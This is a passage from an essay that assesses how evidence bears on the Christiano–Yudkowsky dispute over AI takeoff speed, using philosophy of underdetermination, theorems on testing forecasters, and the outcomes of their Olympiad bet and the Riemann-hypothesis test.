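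Sometimes the two sides' predictions differ, but nobody has worked them out. In late 2021, Christiano thought this was why he and Yudkowsky had no bet. In his view, they got stuck before Yudkowsky gave any probability distribution, not because Yudkowsky gave one that matched his. He tentatively guessed that Yudkowsky couldn't tell what Christiano would consider a reasonable forecast. If so, they had no bet because each man was poor at predicting the other's views, and nobody knew whether the record favored either side.

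A view may also be too vague for anyone to derive a probability from it without adding assumptions. One LessWrong commenter raised this problem about Christiano's claim that jumps are rare in crowded fields. When a start-up beats large companies, a follower of Christiano can reply that nobody else was working on that exact problem. Whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Heavier-than-air flight was arguably uncrowded at the time of the Wright brothers, but flight in general was somewhat crowded because it included balloons and airships. Unless someone defines the field beforehand, a defender could reconcile even a sudden takeoff with the claim.

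The last explanation is that one side predicts narrowly while the other spreads its probability. Imagine ten possible ranges for next year's growth in some quantity. A trend extrapolator gives 73% to the range that continues the trend and 3% to each of the other nine. A rival who expects more surprises gives 10% to each of the ten. If growth stays on trend, the likelihood ratio is 7.3 in the extrapolator's favour. If it falls in any other range, the ratio is 3.3 in the rival's favour. Whether growth stays on trend is therefore an excellent bet, but the rival may miss it while looking for a single event to call likely, since no range gets more than 10%. Yudkowsky often described a large jump as something his view permitted but did not require.

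Such a rival can bet that the trend will fail without saying what will replace it. Cotra's basket of benchmarks is one version of this bet. Christiano suggested another, which he credited to Holden Karnofsky, on how many of ten quantities will have a year with four times more change than any year before.

Of these explanations for the lack of a bet, only complete agreement means that the two methods have equally good track records. If their predictions are vague or unstated, the methods haven't been compared. If one method predicts a narrow range of outcomes and the other a broad range, the results can quickly provide a lot of evidence favoring one of them.

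### Two rules that agree until a date

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented an example of two rules that agree on every case observed so far but disagree about later ones. Suppose the dividing date is the start of 2040. An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same perfect record. But an emerald dug up in 2041 should be green by the first rule and blue by the second. Two people who hold these rules can't find a bet on emeralds that pays out before 2040, but after that, one newly dug-up emerald is enough to settle a bet between them.

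The same thing happens with curves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of data points, however many points we add. For example, these two formulas give the same values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

y = 2x

y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

At x = 6, the straight line gives 12 and the other curve gives 132. If each x is a year, the two agree exactly for five years and then differ by 120 in the sixth.

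Almost everyone would bet on green emeralds and the straight line, but the reason can't come from the data, which fit both rules. Goodman argued that it can't be simplicity either, because which word is simpler depends on the words you start with. We need to mention a date to define "grue" but not "green". Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would need to mention the date to define "green", as grue before it and bleen afterwards. Goodman proposed that "green" is the better word for predictions because it is more entrenched, meaning roughly that people have used it in many successful predictions before. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate too.

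Yudkowsky's forecast can look like a grue rule, because he extends trends for ordinary questions and follows a different rule for AGI. Christiano came close to saying this when he wrote that, if Yudkowsky really agreed with him about money and benchmarks, he might suspect Yudkowsky of using a gradualist view for everything near and switching to a more bizarre one for the far future. He didn't think this was happening, because Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't understand how gradualists got their predictions.

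Yudkowsky suspected that the gradualists were also making a switch, which he compared to a shell game. He argued that the abilities people notice in AI often jump, and that gradualists then point to some other trend that stayed smooth. In his view, when they promise that the visible effects of AGI will be gradual, they have switched from the smooth trend back to the visible effects.

Whether a rule seems to contain a switch depends on the quantity we describe. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile seems to change abruptly if we look only at its output, but it follows one law throughout if we look at how many further fissions each fission triggers. This gives Yudkowsky a reason to expect a break, whereas nobody has a reason to expect emeralds to change colour in 2040. But nobody in the 2021 discussions could measure the corresponding number for AI. If they could have measured it, they could have bet on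 its approach to 1.

### What can decide between them

When two forecasting rules have the same record, people have to choose between them using prior probabilities and the arguments behind those priors. The researcher Carl Shulman made such an argument in the 2021 discussions. He thought that AI that speeds up AI research could produce explosive growth by itself. If a forecast also expected a secret algorithm to produce a massive leap at just that time, without cruder predecessors, he considered this a "separate, additional miracle" that should carry a large penalty. He based the penalty on the history of technology, in which he saw few leaps of that size. Yudkowsky accepted most of the same history but didn't think it applied to AGI.

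The example of methods A and B also assumed that one of the two must be right. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem warned against this kind of assumption a century ago. He wrote that two contradictory theorems in geometry leave no third possibility, but two hypotheses in physics do. Light, for example, might be neither a swarm of particles nor a wave. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists repeatedly accepted one theory without conceiving of the one that later replaced it, even though the evidence of their day supported both equally well. An onlooker who takes this seriously might reserve 20% for some method that nobody has thought of, which leaves 48% for A and 32% for B. Even a clear defeat for B would then not establish A.

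Agreement between rival theories may be permanent or temporary. Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no observation can ever show which is true. The arrival of AGI, by contrast, will distinguish between rival forecasts of it. The philosopher Larry Sklar calls this "transient" underdetermination, in which theories make different predictions but the evidence available now supports them about equally.

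The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories can agree about everything observable now and disagree in a few years, even if neither changes. Deriving predictions from a theory requires auxiliary assumptions, which change as people learn more, and new instruments extend what people can observe. For Christiano's view, the auxiliary facts include how many people work on each problem and how much money is spent on it. Good data on these would let forecasters turn a loose claim about crowded fields into definite probabilities for jumps.

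The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two common replies to Laudan and Leplin. One treats the auxiliary assumptions as part of the theory and compares whole systems of belief, which might still agree about everything observable. The other concedes that any particular agreement may end, but holds that a theory could always have some equally good rival, even if the rival keeps changing. This second possibility is quite realistic for AGI, because a forecaster who loses a near-term bet can revise the near-term part of a view and keep the prediction about AGI. Unlike in most of physics, a deadline also matters here. If the forecasts start to differ only during the takeoff, the answer will come too late for anyone who wanted to prepare.

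### What the theorems on comparing forecasters prove

In a more exact version of the problem, economists ask whether a tester who sees only forecasts and outcomes can tell an expert who knows the true probabilities from someone who knows nothing. With a single forecaster, the tester usually can't. The economist Colin Stewart writes that, under very general conditions, someone who knows nothing can pass any test that passes every expert who knows the process behind the data. They can do so on any data by choosing forecasts appropriately.

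We can see how this is possible by treating the test as a game in which a player called Nature picks the process. Nature may pick at random among several processes, but the average of those processes is itself a process. A forecaster who announces that average has described the process correctly, so the test must pass that forecaster with high probability. The ignorant forecaster therefore has a good reply to every way Nature could randomize. A standard theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomized way of choosing forecasts does well against every process.

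*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) explains that the result changes when a second forecaster knows which process Nature picked. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone who doesn't know which coin it is will give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, and we couldn't fault that forecast if it were the only one. But an expert who knows it is the 90% coin will say 90%, and on average will score about half a bit better on that toss.

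Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that a simple test based on reputation can always identify which of two experts is informed. It requires no prior knowledge of the true process, it reaches any desired precision within a fixed time, and it uses only forecasts that the experts actually made. A short calculation gives the main idea. Let P be the probability that the informed expert gave to the whole record, and Q the probability that the rival gave to it. The true average of the ratio Q/P over all possible records is

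sum of P × (Q/P) = sum of Q = 1

A positive quantity that averages 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. An ignorant rival therefore has at most a 5% chance of gaining a twentyfold lead, however he chooses his forecasts.

But the informed expert can gain a lead only while the forecasts differ, which may not be for long. The ignorant person watching the coin soon learns its bias, and from then on both people say about 90%. If he started out thinking the two coins equally likely, he always assigns the record of tosses at least half the probability the expert does, so the likelihood ratio in the expert's favor never exceeds 2, even after a million tosses. Comparing forecasts can't show whether someone understood the coin from the start or learned its bias by watching.

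Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a different test, called cross-calibration. An ordinary calibration test checks whether the event happened about 70% of the time when a forecaster said 70%. Cross-calibration groups the occasions by what every forecaster said. For example, if it rained on 70% of the days when one forecaster gave rain a 70% chance and the other gave it 40%, the second forecaster fails. Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true process is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, while false experts fail for all but a small set of possible processes, in a technical sense of "small". A similar test prevents several false experts from all passing by manipulation when no true expert is present, but it also fails some true experts. When two forecasters always announce the same number, grouping by both forecasts adds nothing,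 and they pass or fail together.

These results support Christiano's preference for comparing two sets of forecasts over Yudkowsky's proposal that Christiano publish his own forecasts and collect credit. *On comparison of expert* (2017) adds a practical reason for comparison. A tester who rejects an expert must still rely implicitly on an alternative model, whether another expert or the tester's own intuition, and that model may be untested.

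The theorems don't show that a bet about AGI must exist. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test identifies an expert who knows the true probabilities, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky claimed to know them. The test also compares probabilities for outcomes that the tester sees, so if a forecaster's special knowledge about AGI doesn't affect the probabilities for earlier events, no test before AGI can detect it.

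*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) gives a way to test a single expert, provided that the expert's theory has unknown quantities that he can learn from data. The expert has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp, testable prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process generating the data passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test. The paper finds no such test for unrestricted theories. Yudkowsky didn't name a date by which his view of AGI would yield a prediction of this kind. Christiano was more willing to name dates, though he said that how far ahead he could rule something out depended on how long and robust the trend was.

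### Whether success on near-term questions carries over to AGI

Christiano later objected to the symmetry, arguing that his beliefs about AGI were tied to near-term questions and Yudkowsky's perhaps were not. The likelihood ratio alone doesn't show this difference, since identical forecasts get identical scores. But Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence didn't produce his near-term forecasts, so their accuracy isn't evidence for the theory.

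Christiano's success would be some evidence for the principles he used, which he also applies to AGI. Laudan and Leplin similarly argued that two scientific theories with exactly the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support, because one may follow from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

This advantage depends on how closely the general principle is linked to AGI. Suppose the principle is that progress rarely jumps in crowded, well-funded fields, and Alice and Bob both give it a 50% chance of being true. Alice gives a gradual takeoff 90% if the principle is true and 40% if it is false, which comes to 65% overall. After years of successful forecasts, both raise their probability for the principle to 80%, which raises Alice's probability of a gradual takeoff to 80%. Bob's stays at 20% because he thinks the principle doesn't apply to AGI. No near-term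 record can take Alice above 90%, the probability she would give if she were certain of the principle.

Bob's position resembles one that Rob Bensinger of MIRI put forward in the 2021 discussions. Bensinger considered whether some algorithm within reach could do scientific reasoning at a human level without enormous computing power. Whether one exists is a fact about the physical world, and he saw no reason why ships, bridges or explosives would improve more abruptly in a universe that contains such an algorithm than in one that doesn't. If they wouldn't, their history is no evidence about whether the algorithm exists. Bensinger accepted that a randomly chosen technology will probably have little impact. But he thought this base rate lost most of its relevance once we know which technology we are discussing and can look directly at what human intelligence did and what GPT-3 can do.

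Bensinger also suggested an answer to his own question: progress in ships and in AI may both depend on how tractable the world is. A world whose principles are easy to discover and exploit should have more huge breakthroughs of every kind, and ours has had few. Richard Ngo endorsed this answer, though less strongly than he thought Christiano would, and added that both may also depend on how competitive innovation is. Shulman thought that history, including that of earlier computer science, shows that useful ideas are spread out enough that the work of thousands or millions of people averages into fairly steady progress. These reasons for linking AI to other technologies are strongest for other kinds of software, and bridges seem to add very little evidence about AI.

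Yudkowsky's view may imply some weaker predictions about events before AGI, through the beliefs that led him to it. A LessWrong commenter reached this conclusion by separating two arguments for the view. One relies on human evolution and concerns general intelligence in particular, so ordinary AI progress hardly tests it. The other is that the history of technology is full of sudden firsts, such as the first aeroplane and nuclear weapons. Someone who believes this should also expect more breaks in ordinary trends. If those breaks don't come, the historical argument loses support while the evolutionary one remains.

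A later exchange concerned whether a view can avoid near-term predictions altogether. In 2023, Christiano discussed the revenue of language models with a researcher who expected a fast takeoff. The researcher said that the fast-takeoff hypothesis made no prediction about revenue, and objected that Christiano was treating it as if it spread its probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from $10 million to $10 trillion. That spread would give revenue a two-in-three chance of passing $1 billion and a one-in-three chance of passing $100 billion, so the hypothesis would become steadily less credible as revenue grew. The researcher compared the hypothesis to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium and is no less credible for that. A person who believes the law will use other knowledge about nuclear physics to predict the half-life.

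Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed must have implications for AI before AGI. If AI short of AGI transforms the world first, then the takeoff was slow, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect the impact of earlier AI to level off somewhere. He asked where the researcher expected this to happen, and whether he put all the probability of a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and if so, why. Christiano thought that the progress and revenue so far were nearly certain if large deep learning systems were going to be transformative, and had perhaps a 25% chance otherwise, which is a likelihood ratio of about 4. His confidence that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%.

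The researcher disputed the 25%, arguing that people had known for decades that weak AI could take some of the translation industry, supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so $1 billion in revenue had always been an obvious prediction for both sides. If that is right, the ratio is close to 1. Christiano answered that it hadn't been obvious that imitating human text would produce systems able to handle customer support or help software engineers. He seems right that a fast takeoff requires some limit on earlier AI. But until late, revenue provides almost no evidence against a forecaster who puts that limit very high or expects AGI before revenue can reach it.

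Risk analysts face a similar difficulty when they combine expert judgements. They score each expert on calibration questions with known answers, then use the scores to weight the expert's judgements on the questions they care about. The answers to most of those questions won't be known before the decision is made. In a few studies the answers arrived later, but analysts usually have to test the scores by holding back some calibration questions and checking whether scores on the rest predict performance on them. A good result shows that skill carries over from one checkable question to another, but not to AGI, unless AGI resembles those questions in whatever made the expert successful.

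Part of the transfer problem can be tested before AGI, because forecasters who succeed on one AI question can fail on another. In the 2021 comments, Gwern noted that the smooth trend in language models was in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He asked whether anyone in 2018 had used that trend to predict the size at which a model would behave like GPT-2, or begin to learn new tasks from a few examples. If nobody had, success in predicting perplexity had not carried over to the abilities people cared about, even within one line of models. Another commenter replied that researchers also study how perplexity relates to performance on particular tasks, and expected few sharp breaks in that relationship. Christiano said he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue and benchmark scores directly. A track record on those questions would still come from before AGI, but they are closer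 to the disputed effects than perplexity is.

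## How the predictions named in 2021 turned out

In their conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky made one formal bet and informally named other events that each thought would fit one view better than the other. Yudkowsky has since won the bet, and a mathematician working with an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which they had discussed as a possible test. Most of the other events either haven't happened or happened in a way that is hard to score.

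### The Olympiad bet

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet that Yudkowsky would win if an AI reached the gold-medal cutoff at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours on each of two days. These terms came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a standing challenge to AI researchers. Yudkowsky objected to the challenge's rule that researchers must publish their AI before the first day of the contest, since an AI could be good enough to win gold and still fail for that reason. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 of 42 points on the six problems, one point short of that year's gold cutoff, and took longer than contestants are allowed.

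By then people were arguing about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken in 2021 of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but the Olympiad takes place in July. An AI built in autumn 2025 would have satisfied his wording but not the terms Christiano later wrote down. The online prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* added to the confusion, because the deadline in its title was "by 2025" until July 2024, when it became "by the end of 2025".

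In a comment there before the 2025 contest, Christiano admitted that he had also said "end of 2025" early on, before he had looked at any problems. To define something they could bet on, he used the Grand Challenge's version and gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky never corrected him. Christiano would have said about 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December, and much more if it could attempt any past exam paper. If Yudkowsky claimed victory for an attempt late in the year, Christiano wouldn't love it but wouldn't call it crazy, and it would mean that "we just weren't predicting the same event".

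A gold medal would have given Yudkowsky a likelihood ratio of 1.6, or about two thirds of a bit, against a forecast of 10%, instead of a full bit against 8%.

In his comment, Christiano also specified many details that a simple question can leave open. He would accept proofs in ordinary or formal language, but the AI had to choose a single proof for each problem, and he would give no partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A company could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best, but one system could split its computing power among a hundred approaches if it chose between them automatically. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would assume nobody had done so unless there were clear signs otherwise.

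OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July, and Google DeepMind announced one two days later. Each company's AI solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. OpenAI used an experimental language model with no tools or internet access, in two sessions of four and a half hours, and had three former medallists grade the proofs. Google DeepMind had arranged its entry with the organisers, so the Olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs and its president confirmed the score.

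The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time against comparing such results with each other or with human scores unless the companies had published their methods beforehand. A student who might miss a bronze medal under exam conditions could reliably win gold if given several days per problem, or if a team leader submitted only the best of six attempts. Christiano's conditions excluded most of the advantages Tao listed, and the official grading removed most of the remaining doubt. A commenter on the bet first thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the bet's standards. Another later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The argument about the deadline no longer mattered because the medal came at the July contest.

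Someone who had trusted the two men equally and took their numbers at face value would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. If no AI had won, Christiano's share would have risen only to 52%, because the likelihood ratio in his favour would have been about 1.1. The bet was unlikely to reveal much on average. The expected evidence for the correct forecaster was 0.04 bits if Christiano's 8% was exactly right, and 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's 16% was.

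### What a gold medal was supposed to change

When Christiano published the bet in February 2022, he also wrote how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, because a medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors set the pace of AI, rather than slow, smooth growth in model size. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general, which would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

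These changes are large for one exam result. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by 2.3, which is slightly more than the factor of 2 by which he thought Yudkowsky should gain on him. For his numbers to be consistent, four years without a medal should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to

(0.30 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92 ≈ 0.28

All of this concerns when powerful AI will come and how suddenly. Christiano expected to learn very little about whether his way of forecasting works. He had no trend to extend. He also pointed out that few people had worked on machine theorem-proving, so an AI winning a medal could not be evidence against his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem-proving has little economic value, so a medal also could not be evidence against his belief that heavy investment will come before AGI. He thought that he and Yudkowsky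 favoured similar methods for forecasting theorem-proving. Other questions would have tested these beliefs, but he wrote that "we weren't able to pick out a disagreement on any of them."

That list is credible because Christiano wrote it more than three years before he lost the bet. It also means that the only bet the two men made had little to do with the argument that led to it. Yudkowsky had questioned whether Christiano's style of thought had any connection to reality, but the bet he won was about a subject to which, by Christiano's account, that style of thought barely applied.

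Christiano had also said that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He had made a separate 4% forecast about the hardest problem on a paper, with a fixed rule for choosing that problem. The rule picked problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case the rule picked problem 3. In 2025 it picked problem 6, which neither company's AI solved. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system did solve problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which the system did not solve. The outcome was the one Christiano had thought likely, but his forecast gained him nothing against Yudkowsky, who never gave a number for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

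The way AI systems won gold in 2025 reflects less well on Christiano's forecast. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win by luck in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less, by solving geometry, inequalities and other problems that suit machines. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote that DeepMind's 2024 result fit this scenario well, and that such a performance would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. But the 2025 cutoff was 35, and the winners were general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, so their medal didn't depend on the kind of luck that accounted for much of his 8% estimate.

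Christiano gave two reasons for his low number. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well (he had competed in the Olympiad himself), and he pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. A forecaster who bets only against the one of another's many opinions that seems worst will often win, even if the other forecaster is better overall. Christiano thought this selection was only part of the explanation, and said that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

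The 2025 results give some support to both men's views of how AI progresses. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that its result came from a small team and a research idea that few had believed in, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But Google DeepMind reached the same score at the same contest by a somewhat different approach, so the idea gave OpenAI no visible lead, which looks more like the crowded field Christiano expects. The best AI score had also risen from 28 to 35 in a year, which isn't a big jump to anyone who had been following the scores, although prediction market odds of gold had been low that summer.

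### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In September 2021 Yudkowsky was looking for an event that Christiano's view allowed but that would make the world look more like the one Yudkowsky expected. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI had done much for economic growth. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many people considered it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Christiano expected AI to become powerful by becoming profitable, and a proof in pure mathematics earns almost nothing. Yudkowsky 's view was that a proof has about as much to do with AGI as any economic milestone does.

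Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure would be above 90%. Yudkowsky replied that if he did agree to a high number, it would mostly be because he didn't expect that growth before the world ended. He wasn't sure the chance of a proof before the end of the world was above 50%. He then estimated perhaps 65% if AGI was a long way off and 40% if it was coming within about five years, because faster progress would make it less likely that anyone would get round to this problem. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI.

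On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The groups that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his separate check finished without errors on all 175,187 files. The proof relies only on Lean's three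 standard axioms and also covers a well-known generalisation of the hypothesis.

World output is growing by roughly 3% a year, less than half of Christiano's threshold. If the proof counts as automated, the event he gave a one-in-three chance has happened.

### How much the proof is worth as evidence

Dividing Yudkowsky's probabilities by Christiano's gives a likelihood ratio between 0.40/0.33 = 1.2 and 0.65/0.33 = 1.95, or between a quarter of a bit and one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. There are several reasons to think the true figure is near the bottom of this range or below it.

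Christiano gave a probability for a proof before rapid growth, while Yudkowsky gave one for a proof before the end of the world. A proof that came after several years of 7% growth but before the end of the world would therefore count only toward Yudkowsky's number. If Yudkowsky thought one in ten of the proofs he was imagining would come after such growth, his probability for Christiano's event was between 36% and 58.5%, and the ratio falls to between 1.1 and 1.8.

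Christiano's one third may not have been his settled view either. On 24 September, two days after the exchange, he wrote that a proof would not be that surprising. He did not know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI might do, and guessed somewhere in the middle. He added that an obvious approach seemed to be working reasonably well, and that 7% growth came late enough in his own forecast to leave "plenty of time" for a proof first. These remarks suggest a probability above one third, though he never gave a new one. The table shows how much a higher probability would matter.

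| Yudkowsky's probability | Ratio if Christiano's was 1/3 | Ratio if Christiano's was 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 for Yudkowsky | 1.25 for Christiano |
| 50% | 1.5 for Yudkowsky | 1 (no evidence) |
| 65% | 1.95 for Yudkowsky | 1.3 for Yudkowsky |

The right-hand column is also useful because the Olympiad medal and the Riemann proof are not independent. Both happened because AI became good at mathematics sooner than most people expected, so adding a full bit for each would count much the same mistake against Christiano twice. Anyone who had already moved towards Yudkowsky after the medal should judge the proof by the probabilities the two men would have given it after the medal. Christiano's would surely have been higher than in 2021, and Yudkowsky's would have been higher too, but probably by less, because the medal surprised him less.

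It is also unclear whether the proof was automated. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he discovered it "working with Claude". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes it as the product of "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky specified how much help a human could give. Alpöge is an expert in number theory, and we can't tell from these descriptions whether an amateur would have succeeded with the same model. If his guidance disqualifies the proof, nobody can now run the test properly, since any later AI may have learned from his proof.

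Finally, neither man said when a proof would come, so we can score only the order of events. Yudkowsky noted in November 2026 that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. A forecaster who gave only a 2% chance of a proof by the end of 2026 did badly on the date, even if they were right that it would come before rapid growth. A reasonable estimate for the order is a ratio of about 1.3 in Yudkowsky's favour, or 0.4 bits, and a small adjustment would bring it down to 1.

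The order may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the proof came from a model that Anthropic had not released and the economy has had no time to respond to it. Yudkowsky's view would gain much more support if such models were on sale for years while world growth stayed at 3%.

### What Yudkowsky made of it

Within days, Yudkowsky publicly called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expected the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is below weapons grade but might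 soon reach it through the same process.

He had been less sure in 2021, when he told Christiano that the hypothesis might turn out to be an unfairly easy target for existing techniques while large gaps in the algorithms still separated them from AGI. He suspected that a proof might have little to do with whatever AI ends the world. This was part of the bet's appeal, since he might win with a year or two left to say "SEE!" By that reasoning, a proof would count in his favor but would be only weak evidence that AGI was close.

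In 2026 he gave a reason for taking it more seriously. Earlier successes left open whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but nobody could say this about a problem chosen decades in advance. That answers the suspicion that people had picked the problem after the fact, but not his worry of 2021, because a problem named in advance can still suit machines unusually well. Mathematics may well suit them, since a computer can check a finished proof. His prediction that the methods will carry over to AI research is therefore a separate claim, and he and a critic could bet on it now if each gave a number and a date.

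By then it had also become harder to claim that AI was solving only problems that suited it. Häggström says that on 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, adds that in September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and a colleague announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. Christiano expects slightly worse versions to come before an impressive result, and here they did, but only weeks before. Häggström says that the Riemann proof was a huge surprise even to people who had seen the earlier results.

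Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research and that little time is left, but denies that this makes disaster more likely. Snider argues that AI has become superhuman at research before becoming able to act independently across the real world, and that this order is lucky for safety. Yudkowsky and Snider could disagree without either being wrong about the proof, because it is much more direct evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether people will keep control of it.

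### Spending and salaries

In 2021, Yudkowsky also named events that would count as victories for Christiano. If companies invested more than $50 billion in one model, he would feel that he was living a little more in Christiano's world, and if they invested $10 trillion, he would feel it strongly. It would also count if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year. His own view didn't rule out any of these outcomes, but he thought Christiano's view predicted them more narrowly.

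None of these has clearly happened. The largest technology companies each spend more than $50 billion a year on data centres, but those serve many models and customers, and published estimates of the cost of training any one model are far lower. Whether the first sign has appeared depends on what "invested in a model" includes, which Yudkowsky didn't say. Spending of $10 trillion would have been noticed, since it is about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Companies have offered a few star AI researchers pay packages worth far more than $20 million, but ordinary programmers earn nowhere near that.

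This shouldn't count against Christiano, because he never accepted most of these predictions as his. When Yudkowsky repeated the list under the Olympiad bet in 2022, this time with programmers earning $10 million, Christiano replied that he did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much. He also didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on training a model until people had already faced the main risk from misaligned AI. Yudkowsky's description of Christiano's view was more extreme than what Christiano believed.

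Christiano suggested softer versions, such as a training run costing $1 billion, and assumed that he thought this much more likely than Yudkowsky did. Leading developers have very probably reached that figure by now, but Christiano gains nothing from it because neither of them gave a probability. If he had said 80% and Yudkowsky 40%, he would have regained the bit he lost on the Olympiad.

The third item on Yudkowsky's list was world output doubling within four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano did predict this and offered to bet on it. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet before 2045 unless the world was ending, so he proposed to pay Yudkowsky once there was clearly no time left for four years of fast growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. World output is growing by 3% a year, so neither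 man is close to winning.

### Single innovations

The most promising test in September 2021 was Christiano's forecast that, within a few years, single innovations in crowded fields would very rarely improve results more than quadrupling the computing power would. He said it would count significantly against his view if, in the following year, DeepMind matched the translation quality of its sister laboratory, Google Brain, with a tenth of the training computation. That did not happen, and Google merged the two laboratories in 2023.

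This prediction is hard to score mainly because leading companies have mostly stopped saying how much computing power they use. Yudkowsky had thought it very unlikely that anyone would publish the necessary figures for expensive models. He also pointed out that one could measure either how little computation a new method needs to match the old best result or how much extra computation the old method would need to match the new one, and that the two measures could give different answers. Both men said that a large gap on the first measure would surprise them more. Yudkowsky expected old methods to stop improving eventually, however much computation they got, so he would be less surprised if one failed to catch up.

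The strongest candidate since then is probably the training of language models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced publicly in September 2024. Brown says that OpenAI's first such model reasoned for seconds, while the one that reached gold standard at the Olympiad reasoned for hours. If an ordinary language model could not have solved those problems at any affordable size, the second comparison makes the improvement look enormous. The first comparison is less clear, because Christiano was comparing amounts of training, and the new models also use far more computation for each answer. The improvement also did not come from one idea or one group, since several companies built such models within months of each other and improved them step by step.

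Each could therefore claim the episode for his own side, as each had claimed the history of deep learning. When they discussed that history on 24 September, Yudkowsky described one big insight about how to train deep networks, while Christiano saw an accumulation of small insights, mostly from different places. Christiano granted that one could also call it an accumulation of big insights. Scoring his forecast now would require deciding what counts as a single innovation, which they did not settle in 2021.

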